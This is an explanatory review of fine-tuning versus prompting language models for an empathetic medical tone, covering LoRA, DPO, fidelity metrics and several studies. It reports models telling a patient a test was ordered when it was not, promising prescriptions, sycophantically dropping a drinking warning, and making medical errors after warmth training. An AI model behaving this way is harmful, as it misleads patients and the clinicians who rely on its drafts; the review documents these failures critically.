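# Fine-tuning or prompting a language model for an empathetic medical tone: cost, data and reliability

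## How training, prompting and editing set a model's tone

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks among the likely ones. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT use these models, and hospitals have begun to test them on messages patients send to their doctors.

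The tone of a reply to a patient is the way it words its facts and advice. Empathy is wording that recognises and responds to the reader's feelings. Warmth is broader. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Physicians under time pressure often write with little of either. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews research linking empathetic communication with better adherence to medical advice and more satisfied patients. A developer can try to make a model's replies warmer or more empathetic by fine-tuning it on empathetic dialogue, instructing it through a prompt, or having it edit what a clinician has already written. Most published experiments on these approaches used models from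 2024 and 2025, such as Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their figures may not carry over to current models.

### One question and a terse reply

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the Mayo Clinic, begin their paper with a patient who asks about cycling again after a prostatectomy, the surgical removal of the prostate. The physician answers accurately but curtly. A hypothetical answer of this kind, assuming it is right for this patient, would be "No cycling for six weeks after surgery. Start with short rides."

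To fine-tune a model, a developer collects many patient questions with kindly worded answers and trains the model on them beforehand. The model then receives the question alone. To prompt a model, the developer skips the training and places an instruction ahead of the question, for instance to acknowledge the patient's worry before giving advice. In both cases the model writes the whole reply, which is known as direct generation, so it has to supply the number of weeks itself.

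Editing starts from the physician's two sentences. The model receives them with the question and a request to make them kinder, and might return, "I know you are keen to get back on your bike. Please hold off for six weeks after surgery, and begin with short rides." The physician still makes the medical decision. A developer could also fine-tune a model to edit better, but Luo and colleagues edited with prompts alone.

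### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer pairs example questions with example replies and adjusts the weights until the model becomes more likely to produce those replies. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, write out for doctors' replies. In words it is

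loss = − Σ log P(next word of the example reply | question, reply so far)

with the sum running over every word of every example reply. If the model already gives a word of the example a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. A word with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest where the model would have written something else, such as an opening line where the original model goes straight to advice and the example begins with sympathy.

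The training loss has no separate term for tone. It is computed the same way for "sorry" as for "six", so the model learns the facts, omissions and habits of the example replies along with their wording. Developers can try to keep the content unchanged when they make the examples. Ibrahim and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, had GPT-4o rewrite replies from real chat logs in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve meaning and factual accuracy. They then compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals.

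Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the developer trains 65,536 in all, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the full matrix's two dimensions, and uses the same example values. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose rank 8 for the four models in their experiment whose weights anyone can download.

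B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add BA into W, which leaves the model as fast as it was before, or keep the correction in a separate file and swap it for another. The saving limits what training can change, since a rank-8 correction can alter the matrix in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues argue that adapting a model to a task needs few such directions, and in their tests on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough.

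### Training on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the single example reply with a pair, one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [P(better) / P₀(better)] − β log [P(worse) / P₀(worse)] )

P is the probability that the model now gives to a reply, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most effect on training. Tsai and Chen marked a soothing rewrite as the better reply and the doctor's original as the worse. These pairs differ in length and sometimes in advice as well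 as in kindness, and the loss does not separate these differences. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, used DPO with 500 pairs to shift tone the other way, making a Llama 3 model sound less like a person.

Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on scores for its replies. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the developer begins with supervised fine-tuning, collects people's choices between pairs of the model's replies, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The first model then writes new replies, which the reward model scores. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could begin writing replies that the reward model can't score reliably. Developers can also reward specific qualities. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for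 Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) combined a reward for empathy with terms for length and response quality. DPO is simpler to run because it needs neither a reward model nor new replies during training.

### Prompts and editing

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it writes. Developers usually put a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before the patient's message. For the cyclist it might read: "Acknowledge the patient's feelings in one sentence, then answer in plain language." These instructions don't change the model's weights, but they affect its reply because the probability of each next word depends on all the text before it. A developer can also assign the model a role, such as an experienced nurse, or include a few sample patient questions with replies in the desired tone, which researchers call few-shot prompting.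 The examples take up room in the input every time the model runs.

In their survey *From Instruction to Output*, Zaib and Alhazmi (2026) say that prompting is low-cost and quick to adapt, while fine-tuning is more consistent. They note that small changes in phrasing can alter the results. Instructions about several aspects of style also tend to conflict, and the output then favours one aspect over the others. This is a problem for a clinic that wants replies to be warm, professional and short.

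A prompt affects a model's replies only while it is present. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every reply, including the reply to a request to check a dose or a question with no emotion in it. A developer who has kept a LoRA correction in its own file can detach it, but it also affects every reply while attached. Fine-tuning can cause side effects on tasks unlike the training examples, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained for warmth made more factual errors than the originals. Prompting and fine-tuning can use the same wording, as in that study, which used one set of warmth instructions both to rewrite the training replies and, in a separate test, as a system prompt.

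Because a system prompt applies to every conversation, a bad change to it can do wide damage. Dingler (2026) reports in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that in May 2025 one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok pushed political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. A model's behaviour can also change while the prompt stays the same, at least when another company runs and updates the model. Dingler cites a test in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 84% right on a task and the June version got 51% right on the same task.

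Unlike the other methods, editing by prompt gives the model a finished reply to revise. The simplest prompt that Luo and colleagues tried includes the patient's question and the physician's response, and asks for a more empathetic version that keeps the original meaning and writing style. A stricter version also tells the model not to add medical facts that the physician did not state, new follow-up suggestions or false reassurance, and to keep roughly the same length. The model does not need to know about recovery from surgery to make these edits, although it may add such information anyway.

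### Factual accuracy and fidelity

Studies of tone use "reliability", "factuality" or "knowledge" to refer to two different measures, factual accuracy and fidelity. Factual accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference answer, such as the key to a medical examination. Fidelity is how far an edited text keeps the facts of its source and adds no new ones. An edited text can be faithful to its source and still be inaccurate, because the source may be wrong.

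Suppose the edited reply to the cyclist keeps the six weeks and the short rides but adds that "a seat with a bit more cushioning can be beneficial", an addition Luo and colleagues found in their edited replies. The added advice is probably accurate, but the reply fails on fidelity because the physician never mentioned a seat. If the physician had typed "six days" by mistake, an edit that repeated the error in kinder words would have perfect fidelity but could hurt the patient.

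To put numbers on fidelity, Luo and colleagues have a model split each text into separate medical facts and check whether the other text supports each one:

fact-recall = supported facts of the physician's reply ÷ all facts of the physician's reply

fact-precision = supported facts of the new reply ÷ all facts of the new reply

Low recall means the new reply has lost information, and low precision means it has added some. The physician's reply to the cyclist contains two facts, and the edited reply contains those two plus a third. Recall is therefore 2/2, or 1, and precision is 2/3, or 0.67.

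These scores are hard to interpret for direct generation, where the model never receives the physician's answer. A model that recommends eight weeks and a check-up would score zero on both, even if another urologist would have given the same advice. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such replies may be "medically sound but factually divergent" from the physician's message. A low score therefore shows only that the advice differs from one doctor's.

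An example from Tsai and Chen has the same ambiguity. A patient whose eardrum ruptured seven years ago asks why the ear still hurts, and the doctor replies briefly that an eardrum heals the way cut skin does. The model's empathetic reply, printed beside the doctor's, calls the concern understandable, suggests scar tissue as the cause, and recommends a further examination, avoiding loud noise and perhaps more treatment. The doctor gave none of that advice, and only a clinician could judge whether it suits the patient. Tsai and Chen assess medical knowledge with BLEU and ROUGE, standard scores based on the words and phrases that a model's reply shares with the doctor's. These scores do not test accuracy, and they are at best a rough measure of fidelity, since a reply can reverse the doctor's meaning by dropping a "not" and still share nearly every word.

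### Measuring tone

Tone has no correct answer to check against, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people. In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024), clinicians graded replies on whether they acknowledged the patient's feelings, sounded compassionate and would make the patient feel heard. Two graders' agreement on empathy was only 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement on correctness was no better, at 0.30, so the problem may be partly with grading by points. Shi and colleagues found that people give widely different scores but tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathetic. Comparisons are therefore safer evidence than averages on a five-point scale. They are still slow and expensive to collect, and a clinician's sense of what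 comforts a patient may not match the patient's.

Many studies use a language model as a judge, giving it two replies and asking which is more empathetic. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human comparisons 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, with weaker results when the two replies differed only subtly. Luo and colleagues allowed an earlier judge to declare a tie, which raised its alignment score with human annotators from 0.23 to 0.57 with Qwen3 and to 0.55 with Llama 3. There were only three annotators, all patients, so these scores are weak evidence.

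The main weakness of model judges is that the verdict can depend on the judge when two sets of replies are close in quality. Luo and colleagues compared replies that a small Llama 3 model had generated directly with replies that it had edited. Qwen3 chose each kind in 27.0% of the pairs and left the rest undecided, while Llama 3 chose direct generation in 67.5% of the same pairs and editing in 32.5%. Zaib and Alhazmi also raise a concern about circularity when models of one family both write and judge the replies.

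Word-likelihood scores avoid opinions altogether. Cheng and colleagues built a family of them called SocioT, which relies on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For warmth, the score compares the probability of a text after phrases such as "The friend said" with its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said":

warmth = log [ P(text after "friend", "lover", "mentor", "idol") / P(text after "stranger", "enemy", "examiner", "dictator") ]

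A positive score means the text is more typical of the friendly speakers. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters and takes little enough compute to run on thousands of replies. The original validation compared the scores with the judgments of four human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other about warmth. The measure covers only English and reflects American norms.

The main weakness of the warmth score is that sounding like a friend is different from showing empathy. A reply such as "you'll be fine, mate" may well score as warm without comforting anyone. When Shi and colleagues tested the score against human comparisons of empathy, it matched them in only 31% of cases, while guessing would be right about half the time on pairs without ties. Ibrahim and colleagues used this score to track how warm their models became during training. They also collected human ratings,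 which confirmed that people perceived the trained models' replies as warmer than those of the original models.

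## Models fine-tuned on empathetic medical dialogue

To fine-tune a model for an empathetic medical tone, a developer needs thousands of replies that are both kind and medically sound, and few exist. Wu, Hsu and Lee (2024) observe in *EHDChat* that datasets of emotional-support conversations contain little medicine, while datasets of medical consultations contain little empathy. Most developers have therefore used a language model either to add sympathy to real consultations or to invent whole conversations.

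### Rewriting real consultations

Tsai and Chen, at National Taiwan University, started with about 100,000 real questions and answers from the website HealthCareMagic, where doctors often reply very briefly. Llama 3.1 rewrote only the doctor's reply in about 60,000 consultations to make it compassionate, and GPT-4o mini rewrote both sides of about 50,000 others. The prompt for GPT-4o mini named one of five emotions (fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust) and asked for a question that expressed it and a reply that soothed it, with the original information kept in both. For example, the patient with the ruptured eardrum now begins by hoping the question "isn't too silly", presumably to express embarrassment.

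The first part is meant to teach the model empathy towards patients who ask ordinary questions, and the second to teach it to calm distressed patients. Tsai and Chen do not mention a clinician checking the rewrites. Any mistakes in the original answers or introduced by the rewriting therefore went into the training data.

They then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a very small model by the standards of 2024, for one pass over the data. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a third method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs no pairs. Each training reply carries a single label, good or bad, and for a good reply the loss is

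loss = λ − λ σ( β (r − z) ), where r = log [P(reply) / P₀(reply)]

P, P₀, σ and β mean the same as in DPO, and λ is a weight. The term z estimates how far the model's replies in general have moved from the original model's. Training lowers the loss by making a good reply more probable relative to that general drift. For a bad reply, r and z swap places. The good replies were the rewrites from the DPO pairs, and the bad replies were the originals. Tsai and Chen trained some versions on the emotional consultations alone and gave others a first round of supervised fine-tuning on the compassionate replies.

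### Scores for comfort

The test used about 7,000 consultations from a different website, iCliniq, rewritten the same way as the emotional training data. EmoLLaMA, a language model specialised in recognising emotion, scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring each reply was. The original Llama model averaged 0.54 across the three qualities. The best fine-tuned version, trained with DPO on the emotional consultations alone, reached 0.67.

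Unlike most researchers in this area, Tsai and Chen also tested the original model with a prompt asking for an emotional response. The prompted model scored 0.64, so the prompt alone produced 0.10 of the 0.13 improvement. Three of the seven fine-tuned versions averaged slightly higher than the prompted model, one averaged the same and three slightly lower, which contradicts their claim that the fine-tuned models consistently outperformed the prompt. They give no margins of error for these small differences.

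A second judge, Qwen2.5, compared the replies side by side and chose the most reassuring. It favoured models that had received the first round of training on compassionate replies. But EmoLLaMA had scored the DPO model lower with that round (0.65) than without it (0.67). No patient or clinician rated the replies, so we cannot tell which judge was closer to a reader's impression.

### Medical knowledge measured by shared words

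The original model scored 12.8 on BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap with the doctors' own answers, and the prompted model scored 12.3. Supervised fine-tuning on the emotional consultations raised the score to 27.3, KTO to 27.5 and DPO to 23.8. Tsai and Chen take these gains as evidence that the fine-tuned models deliver accurate medical knowledge. They suggest that DPO gained less because both replies in a pair already contain the doctor's knowledge, so the model can learn little from comparing them.

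The ROUGE-2 scores make this reading doubtful. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, which would include many medical terms. The score against the doctors' own answers stayed at 0.02 for the original model, the prompted model and the versions trained with supervised fine-tuning or KTO, and fell to 0.01 for DPO on the emotional consultations. The score against the rewritten answers rose from 0.05 with the prompt to 0.11 after supervised fine-tuning. The models had probably learned the phrasing of GPT-4o mini, which wrote both the training replies and the rewritten test answers. The four sample replies from the supervised and KTO models all begin with "I understand that you're feeling" and end by inviting more questions.

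The samples also contain medical errors. One patient fears HIV after a condom broke, has tested negative several times over three months, and is waiting for a six-month test. The supervised model replies that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV", which makes no sense. The DPO model offers to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, although preventive treatment must begin within about three days of exposure. Another patient took the antidepressant Cymbalta for a few days and later developed burning feet. The KTO model suggests nerve damage from "long-term use". The DPO model offers to guide this patient through "some steps" but names none, a weakness that Tsai and Chen acknowledge.

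Several replies also contain promises of prescriptions, tests or appointments, as though the model were the patient's doctor. This may well come from the training examples, which all have a doctor speaking. Warmth training made models less accurate in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, and a study that measures only shared words could miss such a loss. The reward that Shi and colleagues used to train for empathy could also miss it, because it doesn't involve checking answers against a reference.

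### Writing bad answers on purpose

In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Texas at El Paso wanted a model that could answer relatives who care for someone with dementia. They used language models to produce 1,000 questions and answers for training and another 500 for testing, all drawn from peer-reviewed online sources on ageing and caregiving. For the DPO pairs, they had a model deliberately write the worse replies.

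Umucu and colleagues used DPO with LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model towards friendly answers. For each training question, an uncensored variant of Llama 3.1 8B wrote two answers. One had to be friendly, sympathetic and simple, with no prescriptions and a limit of 100 tokens. The other had to be rude, cold and technical, prescribe supplements or medication, and run to 200 tokens.

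The friendly answer is also shorter, plainer and more cautious about drugs, so DPO rewards all of these qualities together. The prompt asked for accurate terminology in both answers, so the pairs contain little deliberate contrast between true and false statements. Umucu and colleagues still expect DPO to teach the model factual accuracy by penalising unsupported statements.

They measured factual accuracy in three ways. A model judge decided whether each answer was correct given the reference answer, a smaller classifier estimated whether the reference implied it, and another model graded its agreement and completeness in steps of a tenth. All three scores rose for all three models:

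| Model | Correctness (model judge) | Implied by the reference | Agreement and completeness | Empathy (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 → 0.782 | 0.801 → 0.844 | 0.801 → 0.816 | 0.696 → 0.725 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.522 → 0.720 | 0.782 → 0.821 | 0.634 → 0.792 | 0.522 → 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.706 → 0.755 | 0.793 → 0.874 | 0.838 → 0.847 | 0.707 → 0.756 |

These are better measures than word overlap, but the reference answers also came from language models, and Umucu and colleagues don't report that clinicians checked them. Shorter answers may also score well simply because they make fewer claims that the reference doesn't support.

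A more serious problem with the empathy results is that DeepSeek's scores for correctness and empathy are identical to three decimal places, both before and after training, and Mistral's differ by only 0.001. Either the judge hardly distinguished the two qualities or some of the figures are wrong. In the paper's text, Llama's empathy score rises from 0.71 to 0.83, but in its table the rise is from 0.696 to 0.725. The text also reports that formality, the team's proxy for politeness, increased across the models, but Mistral's fell from 0.964 to 0.856. The clearest gain was in readability, with Mistral's answers going from nearly a twelfth-grade US reading level to about a ninth-grade one.

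During training, each question came with an instruction to open with one compassionate sentence and not to invent facts. Umucu and colleagues report no separate scores for the original models with this instruction, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the instruction rather than the fine-tuning.

Developers can also train models on the preferences of real readers. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on feedback from online communities where people discuss their mental health. On 100 counselling questions, GPT-4.1 rated its empathy at 4.83, the second-highest score of the systems compared. The ranking is only approximate because the other systems' scores came from an earlier paper, which generated replies under different conditions.

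### Grounding invented conversations in medical databases

Wu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, had earlier tried to remedy invented facts by giving GPT-4 reference texts. They had it create conversations between a doctor and a patient, with a reference text for each, rather than rewrite consultations. The references came from 4,223 disease entries, based on the Disease Ontology and the pages it links to, and 3,229 drug entries from the DrugBank database. An entry on scabies, for example, led to a conversation in which the patient asks how the mites spread and how to treat them.

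The prompt also listed ways of giving emotional support, such as validating a feeling, offering hope or asking for clarification. Each of the doctor's turns had to combine at least two, and sharing information counted as one. Wu and colleagues discarded early conversations that were medically inaccurate or offered too little support, and used the rest as examples for generating more. They don't say who judged the accuracy. The final collection contains 33,303 conversations of about twelve turns each.

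EHDChat is the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model of 2023, fine-tuned on most of this collection. To help it choose between kinds of support, a language model proposed several combinations of them for each of 5,000 turns and wrote a reply for each combination. EHDChat was then trained further on the combinations whose replies scored best. It also looks up relevant medical text before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation).

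On MedQuAD, a set of medical questions with answers from US National Institutes of Health websites, GPT-4 graded 66.09% of EHDChat's answers as correct, compared with 49.46% for ChatDoctor, a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on medical consultations. Yet ChatDoctor's answers shared more words with the reference answers, scoring 18.04 on ROUGE to EHDChat's 14.18. If GPT-4's grades are right, word overlap can rank two medical models in the wrong order.

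Five undergraduates compared replies from EHDChat and ChatDoctor in 100 conversations. They found EHDChat more comforting in 65% of cases and less comforting in 3%. They preferred EHDChat's suggestions in 34% of cases and ChatDoctor's in 36%, though undergraduates are not well placed to judge medical advice. In one published example, the user describes chest pain spreading to the left arm, with sweating and dizziness. EHDChat recognises the classic symptoms of a heart attack and asks about breathlessness. When the user says they are frightened, it says the fear is understandable, stresses prompt action and proposes to schedule an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. ChatDoctor's reply is less sympathetic but safer, because it sends the user to an emergency room immediately.

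Wu and colleagues compared EHDChat only with other fine-tuned models. They did not test LLaMA with an empathetic prompt, or with medical lookup but no training on their conversations. Much of the gain in correct answers could therefore come from the lookup.

### Examples from patients and counsellors

For *EmplifAI*, She, Pereira and colleagues (2026) asked Japanese crowd workers to recall medical experiences linked to 28 emotional categories, including fear, relief and pride. Other workers wrote short exchanges between a patient and a supporter to fit these experiences. A researcher with a nursing background screened the submissions, and two assistants experienced in medical annotation reviewed them. The resulting dataset contains 4,125 exchanges about living with chronic illness.

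The reviewers looked for harmful sympathy, such as agreeing with an angry patient that the doctor deserves a punch. They did not assess medical accuracy, because the exchanges avoid detailed medical discussion. She et al. did not test the fine-tuned models for medical accuracy either.

Supervised fine-tuning improved all three small Japanese models in the study. The largest, LLM-jp, rose from 1 to 2.47 out of 5 for general empathy, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. This overstates the gain in empathy, because any reply in the wrong format automatically received the lowest mark. LLM-jp's fluency score also started low, at 1.14. The model partly learned how to lay out the conversation. Without this training, two larger models, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 4.25 and 5 for empathy.

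Crowd workers rated the models closer together, giving LLM-jp 3.27 and the two larger models just over 4. They rated o3-pro lower than Gemini did. It tended to offer constructive solutions when the patient might have wanted the difficulty acknowledged first. A model trained on replies that Gemini rated highly could learn to do the same.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, used real counselling sessions from China, involving 68 counsellors and 4,063 clients. Two models labelled the purpose and technique of each counsellor's turn, and the team kept only the turns where the models agreed. GLM-4 then rewrote the remaining 104,897 turns to express the chosen technique more clearly. Two experienced professionals reviewed 216 of the rewritten turns and accepted 72%. They gave the lowest marks for appropriateness of empathy, on which only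 59% of the turns scored at least 4 out of 5.

Eight clinical professionals then rated replies to 70 real counselling situations without knowing who or what had written them. Fine-tuning raised the model Huozi 3.5's score for empathic attunement from 0.33 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2. The fine-tuned model did not differ significantly from the original counsellors on this or on helpfulness, safety or choice of support. These blind ratings by clinicians are stronger evidence of better tone than ratings by a model. The clinicians also checked for unsupported diagnoses and unwarranted treatment advice, but the study did not test medical knowledge. CharacterGLM, a role-play model without this fine-tuning, had the highest average score on every quality.

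Wang and colleagues also added labelled examples of counsellors' replies to the prompt, selected for their similarity to the current conversation. With three examples, the fine-tuned Huozi model's automatic score for empathic expression rose from 0.68 to 0.79. The technique also improved other models.

### The same model with an empathetic prompt

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model doesn't show whether fine-tuning was necessary, because the original might have done as well with an empathetic prompt. Two studies from 2026 include a test of the original with such a prompt, both on counselling rather than general medicine. The table below shows their results with those of Tsai and Chen. The scales differ, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

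| Study and model | Measure | Original | With prompt | Best fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Chen, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotional intensity | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Lee, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *PromptSense*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Average of five qualities, out of 10 | 8.73 | 8.85 | 8.74 |
| Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, Qwen3-8B | Share of comparisons won on attunement | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

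Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 2,612 exchanges with therapists from the website Counsel Chat, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using scores from a language model judge. Their prompt told the model to act as a compassionate psychologist, limited it to five sentences, and included a separate classifier's estimate of the user's emotional state. Supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered the average score, to 8.68. With the prompt, the fine-tuned models scored between 8.77 and 8.84, no better than the original model with the prompt. The differences are tiny, and all the judges were language models. One of them had also supplied the scores for the reinforcement learning, which if anything should have favoured the trained model.

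Chen and colleagues studied motivational interviewing, a counselling style for helping people change habits such as drinking. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should respect the client's view without dropping the subject. They used DPO to discourage confrontational replies, and a model judge compared the new replies with the original model's in 142 test situations. Prompting the model instead improved attunement to the client far more than DPO did. DPO also made Qwen3-8B less persistent about the client's goal, and its replies won only 40% of comparisons on that quality. With the prompt, they won 45%, which is too close to half to show that persistence fell.

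In one example, a client plays down having five or six beers in an evening. The original model warns that this can still be binge drinking, but the DPO version replies "That's a good point" and drops the warning. A patient would lose a relevant medical fact, and a count of errors would miss this because the reply states almost nothing. Persistence fell in all three models that Chen and colleagues trained, although they tested the prompt only on Qwen. Three people with counselling training often disagreed about persistence, but their majority verdict matched the judge's in 76% of the pairs with a clear winner.

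In the same study, when Chen and colleagues used only scripted bad replies as the rejected answers, the model learned to rank the pairs but still wrote much as before, because it already avoided such replies. DPO changed its behaviour only when the rejected replies were its own mistakes. The rude answers in *Empathy by Design* are probably unlike anything a standard chat model would write to a worried relative, so a developer might do better to collect the model's actual failures.

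Larger commercial models may show the same pattern. *A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training* compares versions of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, for an assistant that helps health workers learn to discuss patients' wishes for future care. Human evaluators scored the prompted version substantially higher than the fine-tuned one on most measures, though not on quality of information or on trust and confidence. An automatic judge scored the prompted version highest on information too, at 4.65, compared with 4.19 for fine-tuning alone and 4.35 for fine-tuning and prompting combined.

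## Replies to patient messages: a hospital's fine-tuned model and a prompted ChatGPT

Much of the interest in having AI draft replies to patients dates from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which compared ChatGPT's replies with physicians'. The researchers took 195 questions, drawn at random, from r/AskDocs, a public Reddit forum where medical volunteers answer strangers. They entered each question into a new ChatGPT session, then running GPT-3.5, with no instruction about tone. Three health professionals rated each pair of replies without knowing which was ChatGPT's, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, ChatGPT averaged 3.65 for empathy and 4.13 for quality, compared with 2.15 and 3.26 for the physicians.

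ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so the raters may have mistaken length for empathy. Length probably explains only part of the gap, because the raters still preferred ChatGPT in 62% of evaluations involving the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. The raters were co-authors of the paper. No patients took part, and nobody checked the replies separately for false statements. The study also could not show how ChatGPT compares with a patient's own doctor, who knows the patient and has the medical record.

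Later studies filled some of these gaps. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) tested ChatGPT on health professionals' questions about drugs, which are harder than most forum questions. ChatGPT's answers contained wrong information three to eight times as often as physicians' answers. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025), members of the public again rated chatbot replies as more empathetic. They also rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them. Chatbot replies presented as a physician's, much like AI drafts sent to patients under a doctor's name, received the highest empathy ratings.

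Newer models don't necessarily do better on tone. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from Reddit. Over 90% of ratings for Gemini were favourable in nine of ten areas, including empathy. GPT-5 reached that level in seven areas, but not in empathy.

### Two models trained on Vanderbilt's replies

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, moved the comparison from a public forum to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's patient portal, the secure website where patients write to their doctors. They started with LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023. After teaching it to follow instructions, they used LoRA to make two versions, with a training run of five days on four A100 GPUs.

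CLAIR-Short was trained on 499,286 pairs of patient messages and replies from the hospital's own primary care clinics, with names and other identifying details removed. The median reply was 162 characters, about the length of a text message.

CLAIR-Long was trained on the same pairs as CLAIR-Short, plus 5,000 from an open dataset of online consultations. GPT-3.5 first rewrote the doctors' answers in these consultations as informative, more empathetic paragraphs, roughly doubling their length. The added pairs were only about 1% of the total, yet CLAIR-Long's test replies had a median length of 1,593 characters, compared with 200 for CLAIR-Short.

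For the test, a primary care physician chose ten typical messages that needed little knowledge of the patient, such as a request for a sleep aid. Four other physicians at Vanderbilt rated 70 replies without knowing their source. Each message had three replies from CLAIR-Short and one each from CLAIR-Long, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the hospital's own staff. The physicians stated how far they agreed that each reply was empathetic, responsive, accurate and usable as a template for their own. Their median ratings leaned as follows:

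| Source of reply | Empathy | Responsiveness | Accuracy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (both versions) | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| CLAIR-Long | Agree | Agree | Agree | Neutral |
| CLAIR-Short | Neutral | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
| Hospital staff | Neutral | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |

ChatGPT did best overall, but its lead over CLAIR-Long was statistically significant only for responsiveness. CLAIR-Long scored significantly higher than CLAIR-Short on the other three qualities. The study used only ten messages and four raters, so it could easily have missed real differences between CLAIR-Long and ChatGPT.

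The accuracy ratings are also hard to interpret because one statement covered both whether a reply was clinically accurate and whether it "soundly answers the patient's question". A short, correct reply could therefore be rated lower for leaving things out.

The study also does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because ChatGPT and CLAIR were built on different models. Liu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did better partly because its underlying model was stronger than LLaMA. A fairer comparison would have used LLaMA-65B with an empathetic prompt but no training on patient messages, which they did not test.

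### The local voice and its limits

CLAIR-Short sounded the most like a local doctor. The physicians thought its replies were more typical of primary care than ChatGPT's, which they described as robot-like and often too long. Liu and colleagues argue that a familiar voice may make doctors and patients more willing to accept AI drafts.

But CLAIR-Short's replies were not rated significantly differently from the staff's real replies on any of the four qualities. After fine-tuning on half a million examples, it wrote about as well as the clinicians, whose replies had scored only neutral for empathy.

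The fine-tuned model also learned clinicians' habits from its training data. One of its replies suggested ciprofloxacin for travellers' diarrhoea, where US guidance recommended azithromycin. Liu and colleagues found that some of the hospital's clinicians had departed from the guidance in the same way, and that some patients had asked for a particular drug. Other replies mentioned a prescription without naming the drug, probably because the record system had already sent patients the details in a separate message. ChatGPT never mentioned the Covid drug Paxlovid, which became available after its training data ended.

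More worryingly, one of the best-rated replies said a test had been ordered when it had not. Replying to a patient who suspected a bladder infection, CLAIR-Short expressed sympathy, recommended a urine test and added, "I have placed an order for this". The raters' scores put this reply third out of 70 and the real reply 55th. Liu and colleagues report finding no hallucinations (invented statements), so they evidently did not count this as one. But a doctor who sent the draft without ordering the test would send the patient to the laboratory for a test that was not on order. The models trained by Tsai and Chen made similar promises.

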